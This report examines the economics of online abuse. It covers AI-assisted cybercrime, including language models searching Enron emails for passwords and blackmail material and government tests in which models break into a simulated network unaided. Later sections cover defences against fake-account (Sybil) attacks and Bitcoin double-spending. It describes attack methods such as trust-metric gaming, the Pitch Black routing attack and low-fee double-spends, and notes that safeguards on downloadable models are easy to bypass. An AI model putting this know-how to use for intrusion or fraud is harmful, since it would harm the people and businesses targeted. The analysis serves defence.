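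Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company, using a conventional search tool and language models. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run and found about 300 passwords, but more than 30% of its results were wrong. A language model found more than 600, with fewer than 5% wrong. The cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100, or 40 to 67 cents per employee. A model also found evidence that an executive was having an affair. A criminal could use this evidence for blackmail, and a search for passwords or card numbers would miss it.

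"LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits" (May 2025) acknowledges that some of its attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but expects prices to keep falling. GPT-4o mini, one of the models tested, was already more accurate at this task than the original GPT-4, at a hundredth of the price. Mistakes also matter less to a criminal than to most users of AI. If a model reports a nonexistent weakness in 10% of cases, the criminal loses about 10% of the income.

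Some attacks remain unprofitable even when attempts become cheaper, because the density of good targets, d, is too low. Czybik and colleagues spent three cents per person on research and writing. At that rate, attacking a million people in the hope of finding one whose bank password is their dog's name would cost $30,000, for an account containing $100. But the same research might reveal many other ways to cheat each person, so AI could increase d while reducing the cost per attempt, c.

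Larger targets are different. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a British government test of whether AI models could break into a simulated company network without human help. The Institute had deliberately left a way in for an earlier, easier test, but not for this one. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

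Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If a break-in brought a criminal $50,000, attempts costing $168 each would pay for themselves if about one in 300 succeeded. If it brought $500, about one in three would have to succeed. This suggests that the danger will grow sooner for small companies than for people with a few hundred dollars in the bank.

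The test conditions make $168 an incomplete estimate of c. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models access to some internal systems from the start, though they had no login details. The network had automated security controls, but no staff were watching for intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no real users. A criminal would also have to pay for gaining initial access, avoiding detection and turning the break-in into money. However, the Institute described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and the median cost had fallen by about 60% from one model to the next.

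The Institute had also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to stop the public from doing this. Those safeguards may delay such use only briefly. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the Institute's finding that models anyone can download are four to seven months behind the best closed ones at such tasks. The downloadable models are also much cheaper to run, and their safeguards are easy to bypass. If that gap holds, one of them could match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, between March and June 2027.

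Evidence from real attacks is more mixed. In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). Officials were still saying much the same on 3 November (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, and said that AI was reducing attackers' costs (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). That rise may partly reflect criminals switching to new tools rather than an increase in attacks overall. The announcement also concerns organisations, so it doesn't show whether criminals are robbing more people with weak passwords.

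The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of what it had seen. But it warned that AI can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. An organisation that had left such a key exposed without suffering harm may have been relying on the effort needed to find it. For now, the new tools generate a lot of network activity and are easy to detect, though the NCSC expects this could change if their makers prioritise stealth.

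## Fake accounts: provable limits and working systems

The Sybil attack, which spammers used at Gmail to vote for their own mail, is possible wherever one person can open many accounts. Researchers have proved more about it than about most kinds of abuse. Several defences have a proven limit on the number of fake accounts they admit, and some have been in use long enough to compare that limit with observed results.

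### Why a system can't count people

In a peer-to-peer system, users' computers serve each other without a central server. These systems often keep copies of a file on several machines in case one is hostile, but this helps only if the machines belong to different people. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur asked how a computer could tell whether two unknown users on a network were different people if nobody it trusted could vouch for them.

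The only direct test is to set a task that one machine could not do alone, such as solving two puzzles at once. Suppose the weakest honest machine needs the full ten seconds allowed to solve one puzzle. An attacker whose machine is 100 times as fast can solve 100 in that time and pass as 100 people. A harder puzzle would only shut out the weakest honest machine. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time, or an attacker can solve puzzles for one identity after another without limit.

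Members could instead vouch for newcomers. But if a newcomer needs only three members to vouch for them, an attacker who gets three false identities accepted can use them to admit any number of others.

Douceur concluded that without a central authority, false identities are always possible unless everyone has nearly equal resources and all identities are tested at the same time. He thought neither condition was realistic in a large system. His model also favoured the defenders by assuming that attackers could not stop any message from arriving.

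Douceur added that some systems rely on an authority implicitly. For example, a system that identifies computers by their IP addresses depends on the organisations that assign those addresses. Having an authority doesn't solve the problem by itself, however. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity, and that in practice somebody has to check by hand or in person. A website with free accounts can rarely afford that, so most defences try to limit the number of fakes rather than exclude them all.

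### Advogato's limit on trust

Raph Levien built such a limit into Advogato, a website for free-software developers that opened in November 1999. Members certified each other, and a program called a trust metric used the certificates to decide who could post articles and comments.

The simplest rule would accept anyone whom an accepted member had certified. After one mistaken certification, a fake could certify a thousand others. Requiring three certificates is not much better if the program judges each account separately, because an attacker who takes over three members' accounts can use them to certify any number of fakes. Levien and Aiken (1998), in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, had worked out the best possible result for a trust metric and designed one that achieved it. Levien (2004), in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, argued that judging all the accounts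 together could do far better.

Advogato treated trust as a limited supply that flowed outwards from the seed, a few accounts chosen by the site. Each account had a capacity that decreased with distance from the seed. An accepted account kept one unit of trust and could pass the rest to accounts it had certified. The program found the flow that got a unit to as many accounts as possible.

In this small example, Ben has certified a fake by mistake:

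| Account | Certified by | Capacity | Can pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | – | 10 | 9 |
| Ann | Seed | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | Seed | 4 | 3 |
| Carl, Dora | Ann | 2 each | 1 each |
| Eli | Ben | 2 | 1 |
| Fake 1 | Ben | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 more fakes | Fake 1 | 1 each | 0 |

The seed sends four units to Ben, who keeps one, gives one to Eli and gives two to Fake 1. Fake 1 keeps one and passes one on. The program therefore accepts all six honest accounts and two of the 1,001 fakes. Creating a million more would not help the attacker, because fakes can only pass on trust they receive. At most three fakes could be accepted, however many Ben certified.

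In the general proof, as before, all trust that reaches fakes must pass through honest members who certified them by mistake. A member with capacity c keeps one unit, so the number of fakes accepted is at most the sum of c − 1 over those members. On the real site, the seed had a capacity of 800, accounts one or two steps away had 200, and accounts three steps away had 50. One mistaken member three steps away could therefore let in at most 49 fakes.

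This is consistent with Douceur's result, because the site's owner acted as a central authority by choosing the seed, and the metric limits fake accounts without ruling them out.

*A comparison of two trust metrics* (Ruderman, 2004) shows that the proof guarantees less than it appeared to, because capacity depends on distance from the seed and an attacker can change distances. Suppose the effort needed to fool a member equals that member's capacity. The attacker fools one member with a capacity of 400 and 400 members with a capacity of 1, for a total effort of 800. The limit seems to be 399 fakes. But the attacker then gets the high-capacity member to certify a fake, which certifies the 400 low-capacity members. Those members are now close to the seed, so their capacity rises to 25 each and the limit rises to 399 + 400 × 24 = 9,999.

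That is only an upper limit. The important member can still pass on at most 399 units, so the rest would have to reach the 400 members through other people's certificates. The proof is valid for the capacities after the attack, but estimating what an attack would require takes a limit based on the capacities before it. Ruderman proved a limit of that kind for PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages. A reader of Ruderman's post *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant* defended Levien's proof by interpreting its assumptions more narrowly. Ruderman adapted the attack to fit that interpretation, and the reader conceded.

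After about 18 months, Levien reported more than 1,000 active accounts and an "extremely low level" of trolls and spam. He called this strong anecdotal evidence that the metric worked. But he had no similar site without the metric for comparison, and spammers could make little money on a message board for programmers. Computing the metric took only about 180 milliseconds for a few thousand accounts, according to *Attack Resistant Trust Metric Metadata HOWTO* (Levien, 2002).

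Members were less careful than the proof assumed. Someone opened an account called "rms" and claimed to be Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement. By December 2004, 288 members had certified it at the highest of the site's three levels, and only three accounts had more such certificates. Even if each of those members had a capacity of only two, the proof would have allowed 288 fakes. One member was fairly sure the account was not Stallman's but certified it anyway, because Stallman deserved the credit. That member noted in 2000 that nobody had yet used the account to make statements in Stallman's name. Ruderman points out that its owner could also have certified other fakes, but gives no sign that this happened. The low level of abuse may therefore be due as much to a lack of interested attackers as to the limit.

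### Real friends on Renren

Later defences used friendships that people had already formed on social networks for other reasons. The best known, SybilGuard and SybilLimit, assume that an attacker can freely link fake accounts to each other but can persuade few real people to befriend them. The fakes should then form a cluster with few links to everyone else.

The programs look for this cluster with random walks, which move repeatedly from an account to a random friend. Suppose 1,000 real users have 20 friends each, so there are 20,000 possible steps from a real user to a friend. If ten of these steps lead to fakes, a ten-step walk from a random real user has about a 0.5% chance of reaching one. If 2,000 do, the chance is about 65%, and the walks no longer separate the two groups.

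Designers had tested these methods by adding artificial clusters of fakes to real networks. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, studied fakes that attackers had made. Renren, then China's largest social network with 120 million users, gave them data on 667,723 accounts it had banned as fakes.

About 80% of the fakes had no link to any other fake. Every cluster had more links to real users than between its own fakes. The largest contained 63,541 fakes, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9.8 million to real users, or 73 times as many. Most fakes posed as attractive young women or men and sent requests to popular users, who are less choosy. In a smaller sample, real people accepted 26% of fakes' requests.

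SybilGuard's assumption probably failed because attackers wanted to advertise to real people, not because they were trying to defeat the defence. Even the links between fakes seem to have been accidental. Attackers used software (one version cost $37) to find popular users. Successful fakes became popular too, so other fakes sent them requests, and fakes accept almost everybody.

The data cover only fakes that Renren had caught. About 100,000 of them came from a detector that flagged accounts for sending many friend requests to strangers, and such accounts naturally have many links to real users. But Renren had found the other 560,000 with earlier methods, so this bias probably does not explain the whole result.

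Yang and colleagues had designed that detector themselves. It has no security proof, and uses how often an account sends friend requests, how many are accepted, and whether the account's friends know each other. In a test on 1,000 fake and 1,000 real accounts, a simple rule of this kind caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real accounts. Between August 2010 and February 2011, Renren used the detector to ban about 100,000 accounts.

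The test may overstate the detector's accuracy, because Renren had already caught those fake accounts by other means. A false-positive rate of 0.5% would also be far too high for the whole site, because applying it once to 120 million users would flag about 600,000 real people, six times the number of accounts banned. The live detector adjusted its thresholds as it ran, which may have reduced false positives, but the researchers give no false-positive rate for it. They also kept the adjustment method secret for Renren's security, much as Gmail kept its features secret.

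### A ranked list for Tuenti's staff

A year later, a method based on friendships did work on a real network. Tuenti, Spain's largest social network, had 14 full-time employees checking accounts that users had reported, but only about 5% of those accounts were fake. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues designed SybilRank, described in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, to give these employees a better list of accounts to check.

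SybilRank places trust on accounts that staff have checked, spreads it across friendships for a limited number of steps, and then divides each account's trust by its number of friends to get its score. It stops early because every account would end up with the same score if it ran for long enough. If there are few links from real users to fakes, little trust has reached the fakes by the time it stops, so they rank at the bottom.

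Staff estimated from samples taken across the list that nearly all of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts and about 90% of the lowest 200,000 were fake. Checking all 200,000 would take about 570 hours and find about 180,000 fakes. Finding that many from user reports would take about 10,300 hours.

A plausible explanation for the difference from Renren is that people could join Tuenti only by invitation, so every fake began with a link to whoever had invited it, often another fake. Cao and colleagues also argue that methods like theirs don't need fakes to form tight clusters, as long as the fakes have few links to real users. This addresses the finding that 80% of Renren's fakes had no fake friends, but not that they had millions of real friends.

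SybilRank has the same weakness. Above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then 10%, because fakes with many real friends ranked among real users. Four-fifths of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts had ten friends or fewer, so the method was best at finding fakes that had reached few people and had probably done the least harm. Tuenti did not allow the researchers to publish how many fakes SybilRank missed.

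Its mistakes also did less harm than Renren's would, because a person checked each account before suspending it. If one in ten flagged accounts is real, staff waste some time, but no real user loses their account as long as the staff judge correctly.

Later systems tried to use the links between real users and fakes that had weakened earlier defences. Boshmaf (2016) describes Íntegro, which predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes and gives their friendships less weight. The prediction only has to be better than chance. At Tuenti, Íntegro was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank. SybilRank's 90% precision could not rise tenfold, so that gain must come from parts of the list, or a later set of accounts, where SybilRank did much worse.

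Facebook's SybilEdge looks for fakes among new accounts by examining whom they send friend requests to and how those people respond. An attacker can choose whom to ask but can't control the responses. *Friend or Faux* (2020) reports that when a new fake account and a new real one are picked at random, SybilEdge ranks the fake as more suspicious over 90% of the time, even after only a few requests.

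### Freenet's Web of Trust

Freenet, an anonymous peer-to-peer network, has no operator who could ban anyone. On Frost, one of its older forum systems, everyone could write to everyone, and some people flooded every board with automated spam for several months, which mostly stopped useful conversation. Developers responded with the Web of Trust. Arne Babenhauserheide defends it in *The Freenet Web of Trust keeps communication friendly with actual anonymity*, mainly by pointing to how well it has worked.

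A newcomer solves CAPTCHAs, which makes their messages visible to a few people. Anyone who replies without marking the newcomer as a spammer endorses the newcomer. Each reader's software adds up the endorsements and subtracts the spam marks, giving more weight to those from people closer to that reader. If the total is negative, the software does not download the newcomer's messages.

Suppose a mark from someone I trust directly counts 40 and a mark from one of their contacts counts 10 (these weights are invented). A spammer endorsed by three contacts of my contacts has 30 points. One spam mark from someone I trust directly lowers the total to −10, and I stop seeing the spammer's messages. Other readers may still see them, and my own decision always overrides the total. A thousand fakes can endorse each other, but I won't see any of them until somebody I trust has endorsed one.

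This resembles Advogato with every reader as their own seed, and it adds a penalty that Advogato lacked. But no one has proved a limit on how many fakes can get through. Babenhauserheide's *A deterministic upper bound for the network load* calculates that a revised version would need at most about 34 downloads a minute to keep up with other people's trust lists, but this doesn't limit how much spam a user sees.

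His evidence comes from three discussion systems that ran side by side on Freenet for a decade. Frost had no Web of Trust and was full of insults and spam. FMS, where users choose their own moderators, and Sone, where trust spreads from person to person, had friendly discussions among people who disagreed strongly. All three offered the same anonymity on the same network, so he thinks it very likely that the same people tried to disrupt them all.

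This is better evidence than a single site's good record, because it includes a case without the defence. However, people chose which system to use, and those who dislike insults had more reason to leave Frost than those who enjoy them. The discussions on FMS and Sone could therefore have been friendlier even if the Web of Trust had no effect. Spammers may also have preferred Frost because it was easier to spam, which would have protected the other two.

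Frost's history avoids part of this problem. The forum worked until people flooded it and it broke down, so an open anonymous forum evidently does need some defence. The success of FMS and Sone is harder to interpret, because Babenhauserheide relies on his own impressions and gives no counts of spam or abuse. He also gives no figures for false positives, which readers would rarely notice.

He acknowledges that Freenet's spammers had "much less financial incentive" than those elsewhere. The network was also small. He estimated that it had about 10,000 known identities, of which only about 300 were active on an up-to-date version. His conclusion that the method "can work everywhere" therefore goes well beyond the evidence. Gmail's spammers bought accounts by the thousand, and a spammer with that budget could pay people to solve CAPTCHAs and write ordinary replies until the fake accounts had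 collected endorsements. He says in *The path towards decentralized moderation* that a version designed for other networks has not been widely tested.

The Web of Trust later attracted attackers. Babenhauserheide's *The Freenet social trust graph* includes a snapshot from November 2020 labelled as under attack, with the likely attackers in red. The accompanying list of attackers is 277 bytes long, enough for a few dozen account numbers. He does not describe how much spam reached readers or how long the attack lasted, so it's hard to tell whether the defence worked.

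### Pitch Black

A forum also needs its messages to stay available. In *Routing in the Dark* (2007), Evans, GauthierDickey and Grothoff found a serious weakness in how Freenet stored messages and called their attack Pitch Black.

In the mode they studied, each computer connects only to its owner's friends. Every computer has a location, a number between 0 and 1 on a circle, and stores files whose keys are close to that number. Locations start out random, and neighbouring computers swap them whenever this brings friends' locations closer together, which makes files quicker to find.

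An attacker claims a location such as 0.5 and lies about its friends' locations so that a neighbour agrees to swap locations. The neighbour takes 0.5, and its old location disappears because the attacker goes back to claiming 0.5. The attacker repeats this with other neighbours, and honest computers spread the bad locations further through their own swaps. Eventually most computers have locations close to a few numbers. The few computers with other locations have to store far more data than they can hold, so they discard the excess. Nobody can check the attacker's claims, because each computer can communicate only with its own friends.

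The researchers ran Freenet's actual code on nodes for 800 simulated users and started the attack about two hours into a five-hour run. By the end, the network's average content loss ranged from 15% with two attackers to 60% with eight. The test didn't include the extra copies Freenet normally keeps, so a live network would probably have lost less.

The analysis also explained a fault that had already appeared in use. Freenet's users had noticed locations bunching together, and its developers didn't know why. Evans and colleagues showed that ordinary users who join briefly and leave for good have the same effect as an attacker, because they take well-spread locations away with them.

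The researchers who described the Pitch Black attack found no satisfactory countermeasure. Oskar Sandberg, one of the designers of the swapping algorithm, later proposed one, and Michael Grube wrote most of a simulator for it. Babenhauserheide, in *Mitigate the Pitch Black attack (the simulation works)*, fixed a bug in the simulator and reported that the defence worked. Before swapping locations, a computer picks a random location and looks for the computer nearest to it. If that computer is much too far away, the first computer assumes an attacker has emptied the area and moves to the location it picked.

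In a network where each computer has six friends, "too far" means more than 0.037 beyond the average distance to those friends. Suppose a computer picks position 0.20 and the closest computer it can find is at 0.30, a distance of 0.10. If its friends are 0.02 away on average, the difference is 0.08, which is more than 0.037, so it moves to 0.20.

In the simulation, a few attackers could no longer wipe out parts of the circle, though they could still make searches less efficient. Babenhauserheide saw that an attacker could get round the test by giving each computer a few distant friends to raise its average. Using the median instead seemed to help, but he asked for someone who knew more about network statistics to check it. Freenet's website had said since 2008 that solutions were still being tested. The simulation shows that the repair works against the attack it was built for, but not that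 it would stop an attacker who adapts to it.

### ERGO: a proof with a classifier added

ERGO, an algorithm for peer-to-peer networks, limits fake accounts by requiring puzzles that use up computing power or another resource. It can also use a classifier, a program trained to recognise fakes. Gupta, Saia and Young proved in *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* that ERGO keeps fakes below one-sixth of all members, provided the attacker controls at most one-eighteenth of the resource the puzzles use.

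ERGO makes newcomers solve a puzzle, as in hashcash, but the difficulty depends on how many others are joining. ERGO estimates how often honest users normally join. If that is once a second, a newcomer's puzzle takes one unit of work plus one for each account that joined in the past second. Whenever joins and departures add up to one-eleventh of the membership, everybody has to solve a one-unit puzzle at the same time, and ERGO removes any account that doesn't. This purge is the simultaneous test that Douceur said was necessary.

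The rising price hurts the attacker more than anyone else. An attacker who creates b fake accounts in one second pays one unit for the first, two for the next, and so on, for a total of about b²/2. An honest person who joins at the end of that second pays only about b. The total cost to honest users therefore grows with the square root of the attacker's spending. It is O(√(TJ) + J), where T is the attacker's spending per second, J is the number of honest users joining per second, and the O means that constant factors are left out.

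For J = 1 and T = 10,000, the formula gives √10,000 + 1 = 101 units a second. In a more detailed calculation, the attacker can buy about 140 fakes a second, and an honest newcomer pays about 141 units. Purges add at most 11 units for every account that joins or leaves, which brings the honest users' total to about 1,700 units a second, about a sixth of what the attacker spends. If the attacker spends 100 times as much, honest users pay only about ten times as much. With a fixed price of one unit, the attacker could buy 10,000 fakes a second and cause enough purges to cost honest users up to 110,000 units a second.

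This calculation assumes that ERGO knows the honest joining rate exactly and that people join steadily. The proof also covers errors and bursts, but with a much weaker guarantee. If the honest joining rate can double from one period to the next and be twice as uneven within a period, the factors left out of the short formula multiply the first term by about 5,800 and the second by about 34 million. The proof would then guarantee honest users very little in this example. It shows how honest users' resource use grows under a sufficiently large attack, but simulations give better estimates of the actual amounts.

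In the 2021 conference version of their paper, Gupta and colleagues simulated ERGO using a week of recorded arrivals and departures on Bitcoin's network and artificial ones modelled on three other networks. Honest users used up to 100 times fewer resources than with earlier defences, and up to 1,000 times fewer when ERGO also used a classifier called SybilFuse to refuse suspected fakes.

A classifier alone would not be enough. If it wrongly accepted one fake in a million and attempts required no work, an attacker could keep trying until fakes outnumbered honest users. With ERGO, the limit of one-sixth holds even if the classifier lets fakes through. A bad classifier therefore makes honest users do more work but does not give the attacker control.

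The limit does not protect honest people whom the classifier rejects. The simulation assumed that SybilFuse is right 98% of the time, so it would turn away one honest newcomer in 50, or about 1,700 a day at one arrival per second. The researchers took that accuracy from an earlier study and did not run SybilFuse on the four networks. SybilFuse needs data about social connections, which they acknowledge may not be available.

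ERGO also assumes that honest users all have equal resources and are online for every purge. That may suit a network of computers that run all day, but a social network would keep removing people whose phones were off. The limit on the attacker's share is even harder to guarantee if attackers can hijack other people's computers, as they can with email puzzles. The paper leaves open why honest users would agree to do the work.

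## Unconfirmed Bitcoin payments: a defence that depended on restraint

Bitcoin, a digital currency that no company or government runs, has strong protection against spending the same money twice, but the protection takes several minutes to work. Shops that didn't want to keep customers waiting relied instead on a custom that most of the network's computers followed voluntarily. This worked well for many shops for years, and developers argued about whether that meant it was safe.

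### What a shop risks

A customer pays by signing a transaction, a message that transfers particular coins to the shop, and sending it to some of the network's computers, called nodes. The nodes pass it on to each other, and most have it within seconds. It remains unconfirmed until a miner adds it to a public record, the blockchain, as part of a batch of transactions called a block. Miners compete to add blocks by doing large amounts of computing, and the winner earns new coins and the block's transaction fees. A block appears about every ten minutes on average. To undo one later, an attacker would have to repeat that computing and overtake all the other miners.

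A café can hardly ask customers to wait ten minutes for a Bitcoin payment to be confirmed. But if it serves them straight away, a customer can attempt a double spend by signing a second transaction that sends the same coins back to themselves. The blockchain can contain only one of the two transactions, and if a miner picks the second, the café never gets paid for the coffee.

In 2015 nodes normally kept whichever of two conflicting transactions reached them first and did not pass on the other. This custom, called first-seen, partly protected shops, because once a payment had reached nearly every node, a later double spend was unlikely to reach a miner. A shop could watch the network for a few seconds and hand over the goods if no conflicting transaction appeared.

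But miners didn't have to follow the custom. Nodes can receive two conflicting transactions in different orders, so the network has no agreed order until a block includes one of them. A block containing the later transaction is just as valid as one containing the earlier.

### Why miners might break the custom

Miners collect transaction fees. If a payment to a shop carries a 10-cent fee and a double spend of the same coins carries a $1 fee, a miner who keeps the first transaction gives up 90 cents. Under a policy called replace-by-fee, a node keeps whichever transaction carries the higher fee and passes it on. Most nodes run software called Bitcoin Core. Peter Todd, one of its contributors, had written a version with this policy and announced an updated release in February 2015. The policy also lets honest senders replace a payment that miners have ignored because its fee is too low.

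Todd argued that replace-by-fee could even deter thieves. Mike Hearn, a Bitcoin developer who had worked on Gmail's anti-abuse team, set out the argument to attack it (Hearn (2015), in *replace-by-fee v0.10.0rc4*). A thief buys something for $20, leaves the shop and broadcasts a double spend with a $2 fee. The shop spends the original payment with a $3 fee, the thief offers $4, and the bidding continues until miners get the whole $20. Under this strategy, which developers called "scorched earth", the shop loses its goods but the thief still pays full price.

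Hearn objected that miners could pay thieves to take part. No existing wallet app had a button for double-spending, so dishonest miners would have to write one that did, and they could easily make it return some of the money to the thief. If thieves got back $10 of every $20, they could buy everything at half price. A large coffee chain could also drive out a new competitor by buying its coffee and then burning the payments. Each purchase would cost both companies money, but the chain could afford the losses for longer.

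### The argument of 2015

In the same discussion, Alex Mizrahi imagined a group of miners whose equipment would soon be obsolete. With 10% of the network's computing power, they would mine about one block in ten, so they could offer a wallet that tried to double-spend every purchase and advertise that "1 of 10 hamburgers are free".

Hearn replied that people could have made this argument at any time in Bitcoin's history. Many miners' equipment had become obsolete, yet massive double spending hadn't happened. He also recalled a confident prediction that Bitcoin would collapse when the reward for each block fell from 50 bitcoins to 25, because every miner would become unprofitable and stop at once. He wrote that predictions from game theory tended to be "proven wrong by reality".

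The failed prediction about rewards is weak evidence about double spending, because it concerned a different decision. The claimed absence of massive double spending is more relevant, but Gregory Maxwell, another Bitcoin Core developer, disputed it in *replace-by-fee v0.10.0rc4* (2015). He asked how many thousands of bitcoins miners would have to steal before Hearn agreed that massive double spending had happened. One reported case was in late 2013, when the gambling site BetCoin Dice lost money to double spends by, or with help from, GHash.io, then the dominant mining pool (a group of miners who share their earnings).

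Mizrahi had offered Peercoin, another digital currency, as an example of a badly broken system that nobody had bothered to exploit. Maxwell corrected this as well, pointing out that somebody had attacked Peercoin and that its developers had to start signing blocks themselves to stop the attacker from taking over. Maxwell still agreed with Mizrahi that a system nobody has attacked may be vulnerable. Mizrahi's mistake also shows that people who cite a system's clean record may not have heard about the attacks on it.

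Todd doubted that many firms still relied on first-seen. In March 2015 Hearn listed seven ways to make double spends harder, including risk analysis and identity checks. In *Double spending and replace by fee* (2015), Todd asked him to name companies that depended on first-seen, and saw little use in discussing "attacks against hypothetical defences". Todd had helped to reduce the number of such companies. He wrote in *alternate proposal opt-in miner takes double-spend* (2015) that he had built and publicised effective double-spending tools, and that very few people now relied on unconfirmed payments.

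Coinbase processed Bitcoin payments for merchants. In *Double spending and replace by fee*, Adrian Macneil (2015) wrote that Coinbase depended on first-seen, and that without it Bitcoin would be extremely hard to sell to large merchants as an alternative to credit cards. Todd asked how much Coinbase had lost to double-spends so far. He added that basically every release of Bitcoin Core had created a new way to double-spend by changing which transactions nodes accept, and that his own double-spends had succeeded 95% of the time the previous summer. The archived thread contains no reply from Macneil.

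The argument resumed in June, when F2Pool, then the largest mining pool with 21% of the network's computing power, turned on replace-by-fee for all transactions. Aaron Voisine wrote that unconfirmed payments only had to be safer than card payments, which customers can reverse, and that "reasonably good in practice" was fine. Luke Dashjr (2015), in *F2Pool has enabled full replace-by-fee*, replied that unconfirmed payments would never be that safe. A thief could often succeed just by making one of two conflicting transactions spread quickly and the other slowly. The only reason people weren't double-spending, he wrote, was that "nobody is seriously *trying*".

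Eric Lombrozo compared the risk to that of newspaper vending machines, which let anyone pay for one paper and take them all. Ivan Brightly (2015), in *F2Pool has enabled full replace-by-fee*, added the example of a local coffee shop. A $3 coffee isn't worth the risk of getting caught with a stolen card or a fake $5 bill, and the shop can tolerate losing 1% of its payments, or three cents a cup.

Lombrozo and Brightly therefore accepted that few people were trying, but disagreed with Dashjr about whether that was a good enough reason to take the risk. It may well be for a shop selling coffee or newspapers, because an attack has to be worth the trouble. A thief in a café has to show their face for $3, and stolen newspapers are hard to sell. But a website that instantly exchanges one digital currency for another lacks both protections, because a thief can stay anonymous, repeat the purchase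 many times and easily sell the proceeds.

### When people tried

Less than a month after Dashjr's message, simongreen (2015), in *Significant losses by double-spending unconfirmed transactions*, reported numerous profitable attacks on this kind of business. ShapeShift, a currency exchange, lost about 3 bitcoins (then worth less than $1,000) in a week and stopped accepting unconfirmed payments. The method exploited differences between miners' rules. The attacker paid the merchant with a transaction that many miners rejected, for example because its fee was very low, then double-spent the same bitcoins in an ordinary transaction that those miners accepted. No miner had to cooperate, and simongreen described their own skills as "not particularly good".

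ShapeShift had been using a BlockCypher monitoring service that measured how many nodes had a payment and used this to estimate the chance that it would confirm. Todd pointed out that miners often run customised software, so they can ignore a payment that has reached nearly every node. He also objected that such services have to connect to a large share of the network, using up connections that others need, and called this a Sybil attack. BlockCypher's Matthieu Riou rejected the accusation and said the company was working to protect ShapeShift against this specific double-spend attack.

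Early in 2016, Todd double-spent a payment to Coinbase from a friend's living room. According to CoinGecko's *Peter Todd explains how he double spent Coinbase*, the friend had doubted that double-spending was easy. Todd used a script he had published about a year earlier. He bought Reddit Gold, a paid extra on Reddit, because it was the smallest purchase he knew of that would work and he believed Coinbase would pay Reddit regardless. He then told Coinbase and asked whether it wanted the money back. Reddit suspended his account and restored it a week later.

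The demonstration showed that a public tool could defeat Coinbase's checks, but not how often the checks failed or whether criminals were using the tool. Victims might not always have noticed a double spend. When Todd tested wallets that January, Blockchain.info kept displaying a payment normally even after a double spend of it had confirmed, unless the user opened the detailed view (Todd, in *Are wallets ready for RBF*).

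Criminals took far more from kiosks in Canada that pay out cash for bitcoins. CTV News' *4 men wanted after alleged $195,000 bitcoin fraud* reports 112 fraudulent transactions in seven cities between 16 and 26 September 2018. The thieves withdrew cash, then cancelled their bitcoin payments before these were confirmed. The average theft was about C$1,740, several hundred times the price of Brightly's coffee, and the kiosks had no cashier. Protos' *Bitcoin thieves got away with ATM double-spending spree across Canada* quotes the operator, HoneyBadger, as saying "We took the risk". The police never caught the group.

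### Bitrefill's eight years

Shops that set limits did much better. From February 2016, Bitcoin Core let senders mark a transaction as replaceable, and nodes still applied the first-seen rule to unmarked ones. Merchants could wait for a block before accepting a marked payment and keep serving everyone else immediately.

Dario Sneidermanis (2022), in *[Opt-in full-RBF] Zero-conf apps in immediate danger*, describes how a careful business decided whether to accept an unconfirmed payment. It waited for confirmation if the sender had marked the payment as replaceable or if the amount was large enough to interest a sophisticated attacker. Otherwise, it gave the payment time to reach most of the network and accepted it if no double spend appeared. Some fraud would still succeed, but the business could reduce its expected loss by lowering the maximum amount it accepted without confirmation.

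Sneidermanis worked for Muun, a wallet app that used unconfirmed payments to connect its users to Lightning, a faster payment network built on top of Bitcoin. More than 100,000 people used the app each month, and he expected Muun to have to switch off their outgoing Lightning payments if unconfirmed payments became easy to replace. He gave no figure for Muun's losses.

Bitrefill, which sells gift cards and phone credit, did report its losses. Its chief executive, Sergej Kotliar (2022), in *[Opt-in full-RBF] Zero-conf apps in immediate danger*, could recall one successful fraud of this kind in eight years. The company was then receiving 1,500 to 2,000 ordinary Bitcoin payments a day, and Kotliar put the rate of successful reversals at "fewer than 1 in a million", compared with up to 5% for cards. An average of about 340 payments a day would add up to a million over eight years, so the estimate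 is plausible even if the business was much smaller at first.

This is a very good result, but it doesn't show how strong the defence was, because Kotliar didn't say how many attempts had failed. One successful fraud could mean one attempt against a defence that always fails, or 1,000 attempts against one that stops 99.9% of them. Kotliar later wrote that Bitrefill had basically no abuse, had built only a small subset of the possible countermeasures, and could add more if abuse increased. This suggests that few people had tried, as Dashjr had claimed. Bitrefill's rules may have been part of the reason, though, since it held back large or otherwise risky purchases and left thieves only small ones.

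Kotliar worried more about exchange rates. Suppose a $100 gift card costs 0.005 bitcoins when a bitcoin is worth $20,000. The customer offers a very low fee, so the payment waits for hours. If bitcoin rises to $21,000, the customer cancels the payment and buys the card again for about 0.00476 bitcoins, saving $5. If bitcoin falls to $19,000, the customer lets the payment go through, and the shop receives coins worth $95. Normally the shop's gains and losses from price changes even out, but a customer who can easily cancel takes the gains and leaves the shop with the losses.

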